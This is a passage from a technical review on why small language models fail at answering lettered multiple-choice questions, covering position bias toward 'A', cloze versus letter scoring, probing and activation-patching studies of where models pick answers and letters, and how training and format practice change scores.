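A good Colors score does not guarantee that a model will handle lettered options well on other tests. The final Olmo-v1.7-7B scored 99% on Colors wherever the answer stood, yet chose A in both orders on 94% of the HellaSwag questions. When a model does well on Colors and badly elsewhere, Wiegreffe and colleagues attribute its errors to the difficulty of the other test. But the two 7-billion-parameter Olmo models in Gu and colleagues' comparison did far better on HellaSwag by cloze than by letter, so not knowing the right endings probably does not fully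 explain the errors here. The model may be able to link a letter to a single colour word but not to a long ending that it has to compare with another.

Colors is also an easy test of binding because only the right option repeats a word from the question. A model may even know the answer without reading the prompt, as most text about corn or bananas agrees on their colour. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) removed that shortcut by changing the sentences to "This object is white. What color is this object?", and used the task, along with ARC-Easy, to study what happens inside the models. Because the task is so easy, a wrong letter has few explanations other than poor binding. A pass is less informative, since questions with longer or less obvious answers may require more of the model.

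### Twenty-six small models and the letter A

In *A Study on Large Language Models' Limitations in Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, Khatun and Brown (2024) looked for position preference in a wider range of small models. They tested 26 open models with 1.3 to 7.1 billion parameters on 885 statements, including facts, misconceptions, conspiracy theories and stereotypes. They asked whether each statement was true, using five wordings of the question, and always offered the same four options: A for "Yes", B for "No", C for "Unsure / Depends" and D for "Prefer not to answer". They also gave the base models eight solved examples, in which each letter was the answer at least once.

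When the 26 models wrote out their answers, 13 answered A to most or all of the prompts. Another six mostly wrote text that didn't count as an answer. Some of these listed all the options without choosing one, and the base models among them wrote more example questions. Under letter scoring, which always yields an answer, 17 models mostly chose A and two mostly chose D.

A model that always answers A could be answering "Yes" to every statement or choosing the letter regardless of its text. To distinguish these cases, Khatun and Brown shuffled the options for each prompt. Under letter scoring, 13 of the 17 models kept choosing A whatever text was beside it. The other four, vicuna-7b-v1.5, Synthia-7B, mpt-7b-instruct and opt-iml-max-1.3b, kept choosing "Yes" wherever it appeared. Their answers were just as one-sided, but they had linked the letter to its text, so their problem was not symbol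 binding. An evaluator couldn't have told the two groups apart if the options had stayed in a fixed order.

Only Mistral-7B-v0.1 and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 passed all the study's checks. The results for individual models support this count, although the abstract gives different totals that contradict one another.

The study did not score answers for correctness, so it can't show by how many points position preference lowered accuracy. Khatun and Brown argue that answering "Yes" so often must be wrong because only 5% of the statements are true, but their own category counts add up to 149 true statements out of 885, or 17%. In one of the five wordings, the model must also judge whether it is right to call the statement false, so "Yes" is the correct reply to a false statement. Across all five wordings, "Yes" is the right answer to about a quarter of the prompts. A model that always answered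 A could therefore have scored close to chance with the options in their original order.

Two of the models that always chose A in Khatun and Brown's tests, Falcon-7B and the base version of RedPajama-INCITE-7B, also appear in Gu and colleagues' comparison. Both scored near chance on ARC-Challenge when answering by letter but far above chance with cloze scoring. Mistral-7B, which did not favour a letter in Khatun and Brown's tests, did well when answering by letter. The two studies used different prompts and questions, but their results agree, so position preference is a likely reason for the near-chance letter scores.

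Khatun and Brown also added up the probabilities of the four letters and found the total was effectively zero for 17 of the 26 models. They conclude that these models do not understand the task. However, for one of the 17, zephyr-7b-alpha, the most probable letter still followed the option's text when the options were reordered. The model mostly chose "No", which is the right answer for most of the statements. A tiny total means the model would probably have begun its reply with another token, but the ranking of the four letters can still reflect a choice between the options.

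Khatun and Brown suggest that models favour A partly because it is also a common English word. Li and Gao (2025), in *Anchored Answers*, studied the same preference in the older GPT-2 models, which tend to answer A when the prompt has no solved examples. Wiegreffe and colleagues report that Li and Gao could substantially reduce the preference by changing a single vector inside the model. But word frequency can't explain every case, since two of Khatun and Brown's models mostly chose D, and the Olmo-7B base model chose B on MMLU but A on HellaSwag.

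### A simple model of the cost

A small calculation, intended only as an illustration, shows how much failed binding could lower a score. Suppose that a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions, binds the right letter to a share b of those answers, and guesses among four options on all the rest. Its expected accuracy is then

kb + (1 − kb)/4

For a model that knows 60% of the answers, so that k = 0.6, the results are:

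| Share of known answers bound to the right letter (b) | Expected letter score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% |
| 0.1 | 29.5% |
| 0.5 | 47.5% |
| 1 | 70.0% |

The score depends only on the product of k and b. A model that knows 60% of the answers and binds half of them gets 47.5%, and so does a model that knows 30% and binds them all. The letter score alone can't distinguish these two models, however many questions the test has.

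A cloze score gives a rough estimate of k, about 0.33 for Falcon-7B on ARC-Challenge. Its letter score of 27.2% implies that kb is about 0.03, which makes b about 0.09. Random variation in the letter score alone would allow b to be anywhere from 0 to about 0.2. On these assumptions, the model had information about roughly a third of the answers, but almost none of that information raised its letter score.

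Colors also helps separate k from b. The prompt supplies every answer, so k is 1 and the score depends only on b. But b may differ on other tests. For the final Olmo-v1.7-7B, the two-option version of the formula gives a b of 0.98 on Colors. If b were the same on HellaSwag, the model's average of 53% there would mean that it knew only about 6% of the answers. That is hard to reconcile with the large advantage that other Olmo models had on HellaSwag under cloze scoring, so b was probably much lower on HellaSwag than on Colors.

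Even within one test, b is unlikely to be the same for every question. A mild position preference can reverse a close decision, but not a strong preference for one option. Binding will then fail mostly on questions that are difficult for the model, and neither k nor b will describe it well.

Guessing is also rarely as simple as the formula assumes. A model that can rule out two of the four options will guess right half the time, while one that has learnt a common misconception will be right less often than chance. Position preference can also move the accuracy of guesses above or below 25% if the correct answers are spread unevenly across the letters.

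### Whether failed binding is a real incapacity

A binding failure can hide what a model knows, but symbol binding can also be seen as an ability that a test should require. Khatun and Brown point out that language models have to learn how to answer multiple-choice questions, just as people do, usually at school. In their view, changing the symbols to suit a model only confirms that it can't do the task. They note that small models run on phones and laptops and serve as components of larger programs. If a program gives such a model a list of actions labelled A to D and the model always answers A, the program can't use what the model knows about the right action.

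Symbol binding also matters outside exams. Robinson and colleagues observe that predicting code requires it, because code uses names and list positions to stand for values. A model that can't keep track of which letter stands for which option may have similar trouble with code, although a low PPA on science questions doesn't show that it does.

According to this reply, the model does lack an ability, but not one in the subject being tested. Wong and colleagues describe choosing a letter as an additional task on top of the question. A wrong letter may therefore mean that the model failed to understand the question, the format or both. If Falcon-7B can't bind letters to answer options, it will score near 25% in chemistry, law and history, and an evaluator who reports those scores as weaknesses in three subjects will have counted one missing skill three times.

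How models learn the format also supports the reply. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested versions of the Olmo 0724 7B base model saved during a training run of about 652,000 steps. Between steps 80,000 and 100,000, the model's score on the four-option Colors task rose from near chance to nearly 100%. Some versions that did well on Colors still scored poorly on harder tests, so binding letters to answers does not depend on having learnt the subjects. If a letter score on a science test improved over the same period, part of the improvement could come from better binding rather than greater knowledge of science.

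The reply is stronger when a test is meant to measure knowledge of a subject. Khatun and Brown's objection applies when the score is meant to predict whether a model can choose from a lettered list, because a failure to bind letters to answers is then part of what the evaluator needs to know.

An evaluator can check why a model's letter score is low by running a copying task with the same symbols and prompt layout. If the model always gives the same letter on the copying task, its letter score on the subject test is almost no evidence about its knowledge. If it passes, the evaluator still has to reorder the options on the subject test, because the final Olmo-v1.7-7B passed the Colors copying task but answered A to nearly every HellaSwag question.

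## Where models choose an answer and where they name its letter

Reordering tests can reveal that a model is giving the wrong letter, but not whether it had identified the right option first. To check this, researchers examine the numbers the model computes between reading the prompt and producing its answer. If those numbers favour "iron" but the model still outputs A, the model had identified the right option and the answer format kept that from showing. If they don't favour "iron", a different format is less likely to help.

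### Reading and changing internal states

A language model turns each token of the prompt into a long list of numbers, the token's *internal state*, and updates this state in a series of layers. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct has 28 layers. Each layer contains *attention heads*, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a *multilayer perceptron* (MLP), which processes each token's state separately. Both add their output to the state. After the last layer, the state of the prompt's final token determines the probability of each letter being the next token.

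A *probe* is a simple classifier that reads information from these states. To build one, researchers run the model on many questions, record the state at one token and one layer, and label each recording, for example with the position of the right option. They fit the classifier on most of the recordings and test it on the rest. With four options, accuracy well above 25% means that the states contain information about the answer, but not that the model uses it.

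*Activation patching* tests whether a model uses the information in an internal state to produce its answer. Suppose a model answers B when iron is option B, and D when iron is option D. Researchers run the first prompt again but replace one internal state with the matching state from the second run. If the output changes from B to D, the copied state carries information that determines the letter. Repeating the test at each layer shows where that information takes effect.

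*Vocabulary projection*, also called the logit lens, applies the model's final output step to a state from an earlier layer, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score as if the model had stopped there. A letter can score low even when the state contains the relevant information, because later layers may still have to convert that information into a form the output step can use.

### Correct letter heads in Chinchilla

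*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) is an early study of how Google DeepMind's Chinchilla models produce letter answers. On MMLU with five solved examples, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 26% by letter and 32% by answer text, while the 70-billion-parameter model scored 68% and 65%. Only the largest model beat chance at finding the option that repeated a given word fragment, a test that required no knowledge.

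The smaller models failed that test with an average loss (the negative log-probability of the right letter) of about 1.39, the same as an even split over four letters. They had learnt to reply with one of the four letters, but not which one was right. A model that confidently gave A every time would have had a much higher loss, so this failure differs from the strong preference for A that Khatun and Brown found in other small models.

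Lieberum and colleagues examined the internals of only the 70-billion-parameter model, using six MMLU subjects in which it did well. They found 45 components (32 attention heads and 13 MLPs) that supplied 80% of the direct support for the right letter. Copying only these components' outputs from one question into another made the model mostly give the first question's letter.

The most informative components were the *correct letter heads*, which attend from the end of the prompt to the letter of the right option and raise its probability. Preliminary evidence suggested that they depend on earlier heads, which Lieberum and colleagues call *content gatherers*, to bring information from the text of the right option to the final token. The mechanism was partly tied to the usual letters. When random capitals replaced A to D, a simplified version of it still recovered a third to a half of the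 lost performance, but the model itself did poorly with digits.

### A few layers and a few heads

Much smaller models can now do the task. In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe and colleagues studied three that handle lettered options well: Qwen 2.5 1.5B and the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo 0724 7B. They took two versions of a question, with the right option in a different position in each, and copied the model's state at the final token from one version into the other, one layer at a time.

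In the 32-layer Olmo model, layer 24 determined the letter on the Colors copying task. Patching earlier layers did not change the answer, and later layers carried forward whatever layer 24 had supplied. A single attention head accounted for most of this effect. Layer 24 was also the main layer on HellaSwag, a much harder test, which suggests that the model names letters the same way on easy and difficult questions.

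Vocabulary projection showed the chosen letter emerging slightly later, with large increases at layers 26 and 29. In each layer, only one to four of the 32 heads gave any of the letters a substantial score. The MLPs raised the scores of all four letters together, so the differences between them came mostly from the attention heads.

The Olmo and Qwen models took an extra step when the options were labelled Q, Z, R and X. They first gave noticeable probability to A, B, C and D, then switched abruptly to the letters in the prompt at layer 29 in Olmo and layer 23 in Qwen. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that this late switch could explain why some models struggle with unfamiliar symbols.

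In another comparison using Olmo, layer 24 was decisive when the right option moved to a different place, and layer 29 was decisive when the option kept its place but the symbols changed from letters to digits. Wiegreffe and colleagues tentatively suggest that layer 24 encodes the position of the chosen option and layer 29 encodes the symbol at that position.

### The winning option and the winning letter

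Wong and colleagues tested that separation directly in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They trained linear probes on 90% of the 2,365 four-option questions in ARC-Easy and tested them on the rest.

The first set of probes read the model's state at the line break after each option and predicted whether that option was the right one. Accuracy was poor in early layers and rose through the middle of both models. Without further training, the same probes picked the right colour on every question in the colour-copying task in layers 12 to 27 of the Llama model and 20 to 35 of the Qwen model. Each model therefore seems to mark promising options in a similar way on very different questions.

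A second set of probes were trained to identify the winner among all four options, using states from after the list. At the line break after the last option, the winner was already readable in the middle layers, before the model had reached the word "Answer". At the tokens of "Answer: (", it became readable only in later layers, where probe accuracy rose sharply.

On ordinary prompts, such a probe could be reading either an option's position or its letter, since the second option always has the letter B. Wong and colleagues separated the two by shuffling the letters and leaving the texts in place. In the question about Earth's core, for example, the order might still be basalt, iron, magma, quartz, but with the letters C, A, D and B. Iron is then second but has the letter A. For iron, a probe that reads position will still output B, its label for the second option, while a probe that reads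 the letter will output A.

The researchers did not retrain the probes for this test. At the end of the list, the probes still identified the position of the winning option but not its new letter. Near the point where the model answers, they could read the new letter from late layers but could no longer read the position. This is the main evidence for a *two-stage account*, in which the model first selects an option by its content and later finds its letter.

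### What patching adds

Wong and colleagues next tested whether the information they had decoded affects the answer. They paired each prompt with an altered version in which the correct option had a different letter. For the original "(A) white, (B) grey", one alteration swapped the letters, giving "(B) white, (A) grey", and another swapped the texts, giving "(A) grey, (B) white". They then copied the states at the line breaks after the two options from the original run into the altered one.

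In one version of the test they copied the whole state, and in another they changed only the quantity the first set of probes reads, which can be thought of as a correctness signal. They also varied the destination, matching options by text or by letter. A result of 0 means the copy had no effect on the original letter's score, and 1 means it fully restored the score.

| What they copied, and to which option | Llama: letters swapped | Llama: texts swapped | Qwen: letters swapped | Qwen: texts swapped |
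|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness signal, same text | −0.01 | −0.28 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Correctness signal, same letter | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Whole state, same text | 1.02 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Whole state, same letter | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.91 |

Wong and colleagues infer that the correctness signal is coupled to the letter, because copying it between runs has a strong effect only when they match options by letter. A simpler reading is that the signal marks an option as right, whatever its letter, and the model later looks up that option's letter. If so, copying the signal from white to white should change little, because white is the right answer in both runs. Copying by letter moves the signal to grey, which now has the letter A, so the model should shift towards A, as it does. On either reading, the signal affects the answer.

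The whole-state results suggest that the two stages are not fully separate. When the researchers swapped the letters in the Llama model's prompt and copied whole states by text, the original letter's score recovered completely, even though that letter now belonged to the other option. The state after each option therefore seems to hold that option's letter already. The model may link each option to its letter while reading the list, then retrieve the winning option's letter in the later stage.

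Probes could read the winning position at the end of the list, but copying this early "winner" signal there by patching had almost no effect on the output. Copying the same kind of information at the final "(" had a very strong effect. The model may therefore choose its letter from the marks on the individual options, and the signal at the end of the list may be a by-product.

These experiments also cover only two instruction-tuned models, two datasets and one prompt layout. Wong and colleagues did not measure position preference. They sometimes describe their probes as predicting the correct option and sometimes as predicting the option the model outputs. These are nearly the same for a model that gets most of ARC-Easy right, but they would not be for a model near chance. A probe that predicted such a model's wrong choices would reveal no hidden knowledge.

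### Inside models that get the letter wrong

The second stage of a two-stage process could fail while the first still worked, but studies of successful models can't show that this happens in failing ones. Li and Gao studied failing models, the four sizes of GPT-2 from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They gave the models no solved examples and used only questions whose right answer was not A. The 774-million-parameter model still chose A on at least 97.6% of the questions in each of five tests.

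Vocabulary projection traced much of this preference for A to MLPs near the end of each model. In GPT-2 Medium, one of these components also favoured the tokens " a", " an" and " another", which fits Khatun and Brown's suggestion that A benefits from being a common English word. The last one or two layers favoured the correct letter over A, but not by enough to offset the earlier preference.

That last result doesn't establish that the models suppress knowledge. A was never the right answer in these tests, so a layer that lowered A regardless of the question's content would produce the same pattern. The accuracy gains that Li and Gao obtained by editing the models have a similar weakness. One of their tests has two options, with B always correct, so suppressing A is enough for a perfect score.

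Wiegreffe and colleagues' results on Olmo 0724 7B suggest that a model can also fail because it favors the right letter too weakly. Some early checkpoints ranked the right letter first on the copying task, but by a small margin that widened only with further training. Even the final version had smaller margins on harder tests, including on questions it got right. A mild position preference could easily overturn such a lead.

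*Listening to the Wise Few* (Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2024) provides the closest evidence that a model can choose the right answer but name the wrong letter. An attention head computes a *query* at the current token and a *key* at each earlier token, and copies most from the tokens whose keys best match the query. The researchers compared a head's query at the end of the prompt with its key at the line break after each option, leaving out the usual adjustment for the distance between tokens. They counted the option with the best match as that head's answer.

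For each test, they chose the head that was most accurate on 5% of the questions and scored it on the others. The table shows the percentage accuracy of that head and of ordinary letter scoring in two base models, with no solved examples in the prompt. Every question had four real options plus "None of the above" and "I don't know", which were never correct.

| Test | Llama 3 8B: letter / head | Llama 3.1 8B: letter / head |
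|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 60.3 / 61.0 | 59.1 / 62.5 |
| CosmosQA (reading with everyday reasoning) | 54.9 / 70.6 | 80.7 / 84.2 |
| HellaSwag | 33.5 / 60.9 | 39.2 / 64.0 |
| HaluDialogue (choosing a reply in a dialogue) | 46.6 / 52.3 | 51.5 / 56.1 |

On HellaSwag, both models contained a head that picked the right ending far more often than the model's output letter did. The gain is hard to attribute to the measuring method. A trained probe can learn part of a task from its training questions, but Tulchinskii and colleagues trained nothing. They only chose one of the model's heads (Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 1,024) and scored it on separate questions, so luck in the choice could not inflate the result. Switching off all the heads of this kind in Llama 3.1 8B reduced its accuracy to near chance, which shows that the model relies on them.

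The same model scored 78.5% on HellaSwag by cloze in Lee and colleagues' tests, which also suggests that its letter score understates its ability. But these models fail only under one condition. They do well on MMLU by letter, and the prompts gave them no example of the format. Lee and colleagues had raised Qwen3-8B-Base's HellaSwag letter score far above chance with a single solved example. Tulchinskii and colleagues also found that examples recovered part of the hidden performance.

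### Knowledge that a model does not express

Outside multiple-choice tests, *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) offers a precise way to measure knowledge that a model holds but does not express. The study takes many possible answers to a question and pairs each right answer with each wrong one. A scoring method's result is the share of pairs in which it ranks the right answer higher. The model has *hidden knowledge* if a method that reads its internal states does better than every method that uses only its output probabilities.

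One question asks which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. It has two right answers and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Gemma-2-9B-Instruct gave the right answer a higher probability in three of the eight pairs. The right answer scored higher in five pairs when the model was asked whether each answer was true, and in all eight when a linear probe scored the answers.

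The full study used about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Across Gemma and two smaller models, the probe scored on average 40% higher, in relative terms, than the best output-based method. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On about 7% of questions, the probe ranked a right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced a right answer in 1,000 attempts.

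In every comparison, asking the model whether an answer was true worked better than using the answer's probability, so part of what a model fails to express depends on how one asks. The probe also had an advantage, since Gekhman and colleagues trained it on about 2,000 other questions, while the output-based methods had no training. None of the answers had letters, so the study supports the general possibility that models know things they don't express, but it doesn't show that symbol binding conceals that knowledge.

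Two studies of other tasks tested whether probes could recover the right answer when the model's output was wrong. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer recovered the right value in 73.9% of the trials the model got wrong, against about 2% by chance. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) reports that probes can recover the right result of a sum after the model gets it wrong, but raises the possibility that the probe has learnt to do the arithmetic itself. The paper favours the explanation that the probe refines partial, noisy information that the model could not fully turn into an answer. If so, it would be an overstatement to say that the model knew the answer.

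No published study appears to have decisively tested whether small models that fail at letter scoring still choose an answer before they have to name its letter. The test would need a model such as Falcon-7B, which scored about 50% on ARC-Challenge by cloze but near chance by letter, and a probe trained to identify the correct option rather than the model's choice. If the probe reached about 50% on new questions in the lettered prompt, the model would probably be choosing an answer and failing only to name its letter. If the probe stayed near 25%, listing the options may have disrupted the choice itself. Researchers would also need to train a probe with the questions removed, to measure how much it could learn from the wording of the options, and use patching to check that strengthening the signal for the right option made the model output its letter.

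## How the gap between formats changes with size, training and practice

Researchers can also learn about a failing model by comparing it with one that succeeds, which may be a larger model or the same model later in its training or after practice on lettered questions. If the letter score rises sharply while the cloze score hardly changes, the rise probably reflects a new skill at answering by letter.

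### One model at different points in training

Gu and colleagues tracked OLMo-7B-0424's MMLU scores during training. Early on, the cloze score gave a useful signal while the letter score stayed at chance. The letter score began to rise after about 400 billion tokens and later was well above the cloze score, which had levelled off. An evaluator who used only the letter format at 300 billion tokens would have found no sign that the model knew anything about the test's 57 subjects.

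Results on the Colors copying task point to the same period. In Wiegreffe and colleagues' tests, Olmo-v1.7-7B (also called OLMo-7B-0424) learnt to name a colour's letter between 350 billion and 1 trillion tokens into training. In the later Olmo 0724 7B, the same change took at most about 3% of the training run.

A change that fast can make slow learning look sudden, as this invented example shows. It uses the earlier formula for letter scores, kb + (1 − kb)/4. The share of answers the model knows (k) grows by the same amount at each step, while the share of those it binds to the right letter (b) jumps once. The cloze column assumes that cloze scoring captures everything the model knows.

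| Checkpoint | k | b | Cloze score | Letter score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0 | 40.0% | 25.0% |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0 | 43.0% | 25.0% |
| 3 | 0.28 | 0.9 | 46.0% | 43.9% |
| 4 | 0.32 | 1 | 49.0% | 49.0% |

Between the second and third checkpoints, the letter score rises by 19 points, although the model has learnt only 4% more of the answers. Someone who saw only the letter scores might think the model had become much better at science and search the training data from that period for the cause.

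Unlike the invented model's letter score, OLMo-7B-0424's eventually rose above its cloze score. Some of the later gain may come from knowledge that cloze scoring misses, or from a new ability to compare options, so the early jump is better evidence of a format effect than the whole rise.

### Small models in their first 200 billion tokens

Developers want to compare training data and model designs before paying for a full training run. TII, the Abu Dhabi institute that develops the Falcon models, organised a competition to find tests that work this early, and reports on it in *NeurIPS 2025 E2LMC* (2026). The organisers supplied six models, two designs at each of 0.5, 1 and 3 billion parameters. Over the first 200 billion tokens of training, standard science tests gave noisy scores near chance, and larger models did not reliably beat smaller ones. MMLU in cloze form, however, gave clear learning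 curves for all three sizes.

The organisers also compared two 1-billion-parameter models, one trained on a mixture rich in science and the other on ordinary web text. Their scores differed clearly on cloze MMLU but not on HellaSwag. The cloze score therefore reflects what a model was trained on, not just its general fluency. However, half of the science mixture was educational web text, which may also resemble exam questions in style.

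Changing the format did not fix every test. One team built a set of university exam questions that, scored in cloze form, got 0.40 for signal quality, compared with 0.96 for MMLU. Signal quality measures how steadily and smoothly scores rise during training. The team suspected missing context, unexplained symbols and a mix of very easy and very hard questions. TII concludes that both the format and the difficulty of the questions matter.

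Another team replaced accuracy with the right answer's log-probability minus that of the most probable wrong answer. This margin rose much more smoothly than accuracy because it reflects the right answer moving up the ranking before it reaches the top. But the team had kept only questions on which its confidence-based score improved during training, so the smooth rise is partly a result of that selection.

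### Larger models and harder ways of asking

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, took an idea from developmental psychology. A young child who has an ability may fail a test of it because the test also requires memory or self-control, and a simpler version may reveal the ability. Hu and Frank call these extra requirements *task demands*, and the difference between scores on the easier and harder versions the *demand gap*. They predicted that the gap would be larger for less capable models.

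The tests covered 13 base models from the Pythia, OLMo, Gemma, Llama-2 and Mistral families, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The last column gives the p-values from testing whether the gap depended on model size. A smaller p-value means chance is a less likely explanation.

| Ability | Harder version | Easier version | Effect of size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogies between groups of digits | Write the missing digits | Compare the probabilities of set answers | p = 0.009 |
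| Resisting an intuitive wrong answer | Write the answer | Compare the right answer with the intuitive one | Not significant |
| Predicting a passage's last word | Answer a question about which word comes next | Measure the word's probability after the passage | p = 0.005 |
| Recognising grammatical sentences | Say which of two sentences is better, 1 or 2 | Compare the two sentences' probabilities | p = 0.046 |

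On all four tasks, the gap tended to shrink as models got larger. In the Pythia models, however, it stayed fairly flat across sizes on grammar and on the two tasks that required written answers. Hu and Frank speculate that this is because the Pythia models had trained on about a tenth as much text as the others. The gap also shrank over training on digit analogies and word prediction, the two tasks for which Hu and Frank tested ten checkpoints of OLMo 7B.

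The two tasks with written answers are weaker evidence of hidden ability than they seem. A model that can't solve any of the problems can still score 50% by guessing between two answers, but it will almost never write the right one by luck. Suppose a model can solve 10% of the problems and guesses the rest. It will score 55% on the two-answer version and 10% in writing. A model that can solve 90% will score 95% and 90%. Hu and Frank measured these gaps in log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers. On that scale the gap shrinks from 2.4 to 0.7, even though writing hides no ability in either model. The effect is smaller with more options, but in the same direction.

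The reflective task, which tests whether a model resists an intuitive but wrong answer, also shows how an easier version can make a small model look more capable than it is. In one problem, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but the intuitive answer is $3. The larger models strongly preferred intuitive answers. The small models slightly preferred the right answers to the intuitive ones, but they gave much more probability to other, unusual answers. A small model can therefore pass the easier version, which compares only the right and intuitive answers, without having reasoned its way to the right one.

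Guessing cannot explain the other two results in this way. Both versions of the grammar task have a chance level of 50%, and the harder one is close to letter scoring, but it uses digits instead of letters and shows the sentences in both orders. However, the grammar result's p-value is only just below the usual 0.05 threshold, and the Pythia and OLMo models stayed near chance on the harder version at every size. The clearest case is word prediction, which these models are trained to do. OLMo 7B's direct score levelled off early in training, while its score when asked about the next word rose more gradually, so much of what it was still learning was how to use the question.

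Not all small models have trouble answering by letter, however. In Lee and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-0.6B-Base scored far higher on MMLU by letter than by cloze, though it is smaller than any model Hu and Frank tested. Training data must therefore matter as well as size.

### Practice during ordinary training

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) offers a likely explanation for such differences. Developers increasingly include instructions, question-and-answer templates and similar material in the training text for base models. The researchers call this *training on the test task*, which is different from training on the test's own questions. They consider the practice acceptable or at least unavoidable.

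Their examples include two models whose letter scores were surprisingly high in Gu and colleagues' comparison. The developers of OLMo-7B-0424, also called OLMo 1.7, added instruction data to its training text, and the developers of StableLM 2 rewrote some of its training text to look more like question answering. These changes probably help explain why OLMo-7B-0424 improved on the original OLMo-7B so much more by letter than by cloze, and may also explain how StableLM2-1.6B beat much larger models by letter.

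The study covers 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters and divides them into those trained before and after November 2023. To compare models that had used different amounts of computing power, the researchers fitted this formula to their scores:

accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

C is the computing power used in training, c is the point at which scores start to rise above chance, and r is the chance level. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average advantage of a newer model over an older one trained with the same computing power.

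They then gave every model the same practice. For MMLU, this was about 100,000 questions from the training sets of other multiple-choice tests. For GSM8K, a test of math word problems, it was about 600,000 worked problems. The table gives the advantages in percentage points before and after this practice. The researchers created the advantage in the second row themselves by training some of the older models on the same material beforehand.

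| Comparison | MMLU: before / after | GSM8K: before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models over older ones | 7.3 / 0.5 | 19.1 / 0.5 |
| Older models with early practice over those without | 8.6 / 0.6 | 22.3 / 0.6 |

With practice, many older models went from chance to well above it, while newer ones gained comparatively little. None of the differences that remained was statistically significant.

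These results alone don't separate format from content, since 100,000 questions could teach a model some facts as well as how to answer by letter. An experiment by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues on ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag isolates the format better. Newer models had no significant advantage on either test under cloze scoring, but when the same questions came with lettered options, they had an advantage about as large as on MMLU. Memorised test questions probably don't explain this, because they should have helped under cloze scoring too. However, cloze scores level off in strong models and may not reflect everything newer ones have learnt.

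Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also report that *emergence*, the apparent arrival of an ability only once models reach a certain size, gradually disappears as models train more on the test task, and that scores become predictable from much smaller models. A size threshold on MMLU can therefore partly reflect how large a model must be to learn the multiple-choice format from ordinary text, since smaller models can learn it through explicit practice.

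### A short course in lettered questions

Bunn, Wiegreffe and Bogin (2025), in *Fine-Tune on the Format First*, used such practice to test one small model during training. They took ten evenly spaced checkpoints of OLMo-1B and briefly fine-tuned each on lettered questions before testing it by letter on other datasets. Each checkpoint's 32,000 training examples, including repeats, came from SciQ (science questions with supporting passages), SWAG (which asks for the most likely continuation of a scene), or both in equal parts.

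The table gives the last checkpoint's accuracy in per cent. The first three score columns were measured before practice, and the last three are letter scores measured after it. The cloze scores use raw log-probabilities. Only the prompts for the second score column included solved examples.

| Test | Chance | Letter | Letter, three examples | Cloze | After SciQ | After SWAG | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
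| ARC-Easy | 25 | 24.7 | 24.4 | 46.1 | 58.3 | 35.3 | 57.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20 | 20.9 | 21.8 | 33.9 | 49.1 | 35.2 | 49.0 |
| OpenBookQA | 25 | 27.5 | 28.8 | 22.5 | 40.7 | 29.6 | 37.6 |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 33.3 | 33.6 | 34.0 | 41.0 | 52.6 | 45.6 | 53.7 |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 24.6 | 23.8 | 39.8 | 33.5 | 52.8 | 51.0 |
| PIQA | 50 | 51.6 | 46.9 | 73.4 | 52.2 | 57.3 | 62.4 |
| Colors, four options | 25 | 31.0 | 22.0 | 97.0 | 100 | 67.0 | 100 |
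| Colors, ten options | 10 | 9.0 | 12.0 | 97.0 | 99.0 | 15.0 | 85.0 |

Before practice, the model scored close to chance on every test when answering by letter, and solved examples didn't help. After practice on both datasets, its ARC-Easy score rose by 33 points and its four-option Colors score was perfect. On ARC-Easy and SocialIQA, scores with practice also rose steadily from one checkpoint to the next, while scores without practice were flat or noisy.

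Bunn and colleagues conclude that standard methods underestimate what a model knows. This is clearly true of the letter scores here, but less clear for cloze scoring, because raw log-probabilities are a poor way to score some of these tests. On OpenBookQA, raw log-probabilities give 22.5%, below chance, as they did for other small models. Gu and colleagues, using five solved examples and a scoring rule chosen for each test, got cloze scores for OLMo-1B of 47.6% on OpenBookQA, 68.3% on ARC-Easy, 62.2% on CommonsenseQA and 65.2% on HellaSwag. All four are higher than any of the letter scores after practice. The comparison is loose, since Gu and colleagues' OLMo-1B had probably trained on more text, but practice may have revealed only part of the knowledge that a better cloze test would have shown.

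The model's scores depended heavily on which questions it practiced on. After SciQ alone, it scored 100% on four-option Colors but only 33.5% on HellaSwag, below its cloze score. After SWAG alone, it scored 52.8% on HellaSwag but 35.3% on ARC-Easy. Part of the reason may be that SciQ is good practice in copying. TII found that 82% of SciQ questions contain the answer word for word in the prompt, so a model can often answer by finding the matching text and naming its letter. Colors requires the same skill, but HellaSwag requires comparing four long endings, and SWAG is better preparation for that.

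The model's score on Colors dropped from 100% to 85% with ten options, which Bunn and colleagues attribute to practice questions that had only four. That can't be the whole reason, because the SciQ practice questions also had only four options and the model still scored 99% with ten.

### Whether recovery shows earlier knowledge

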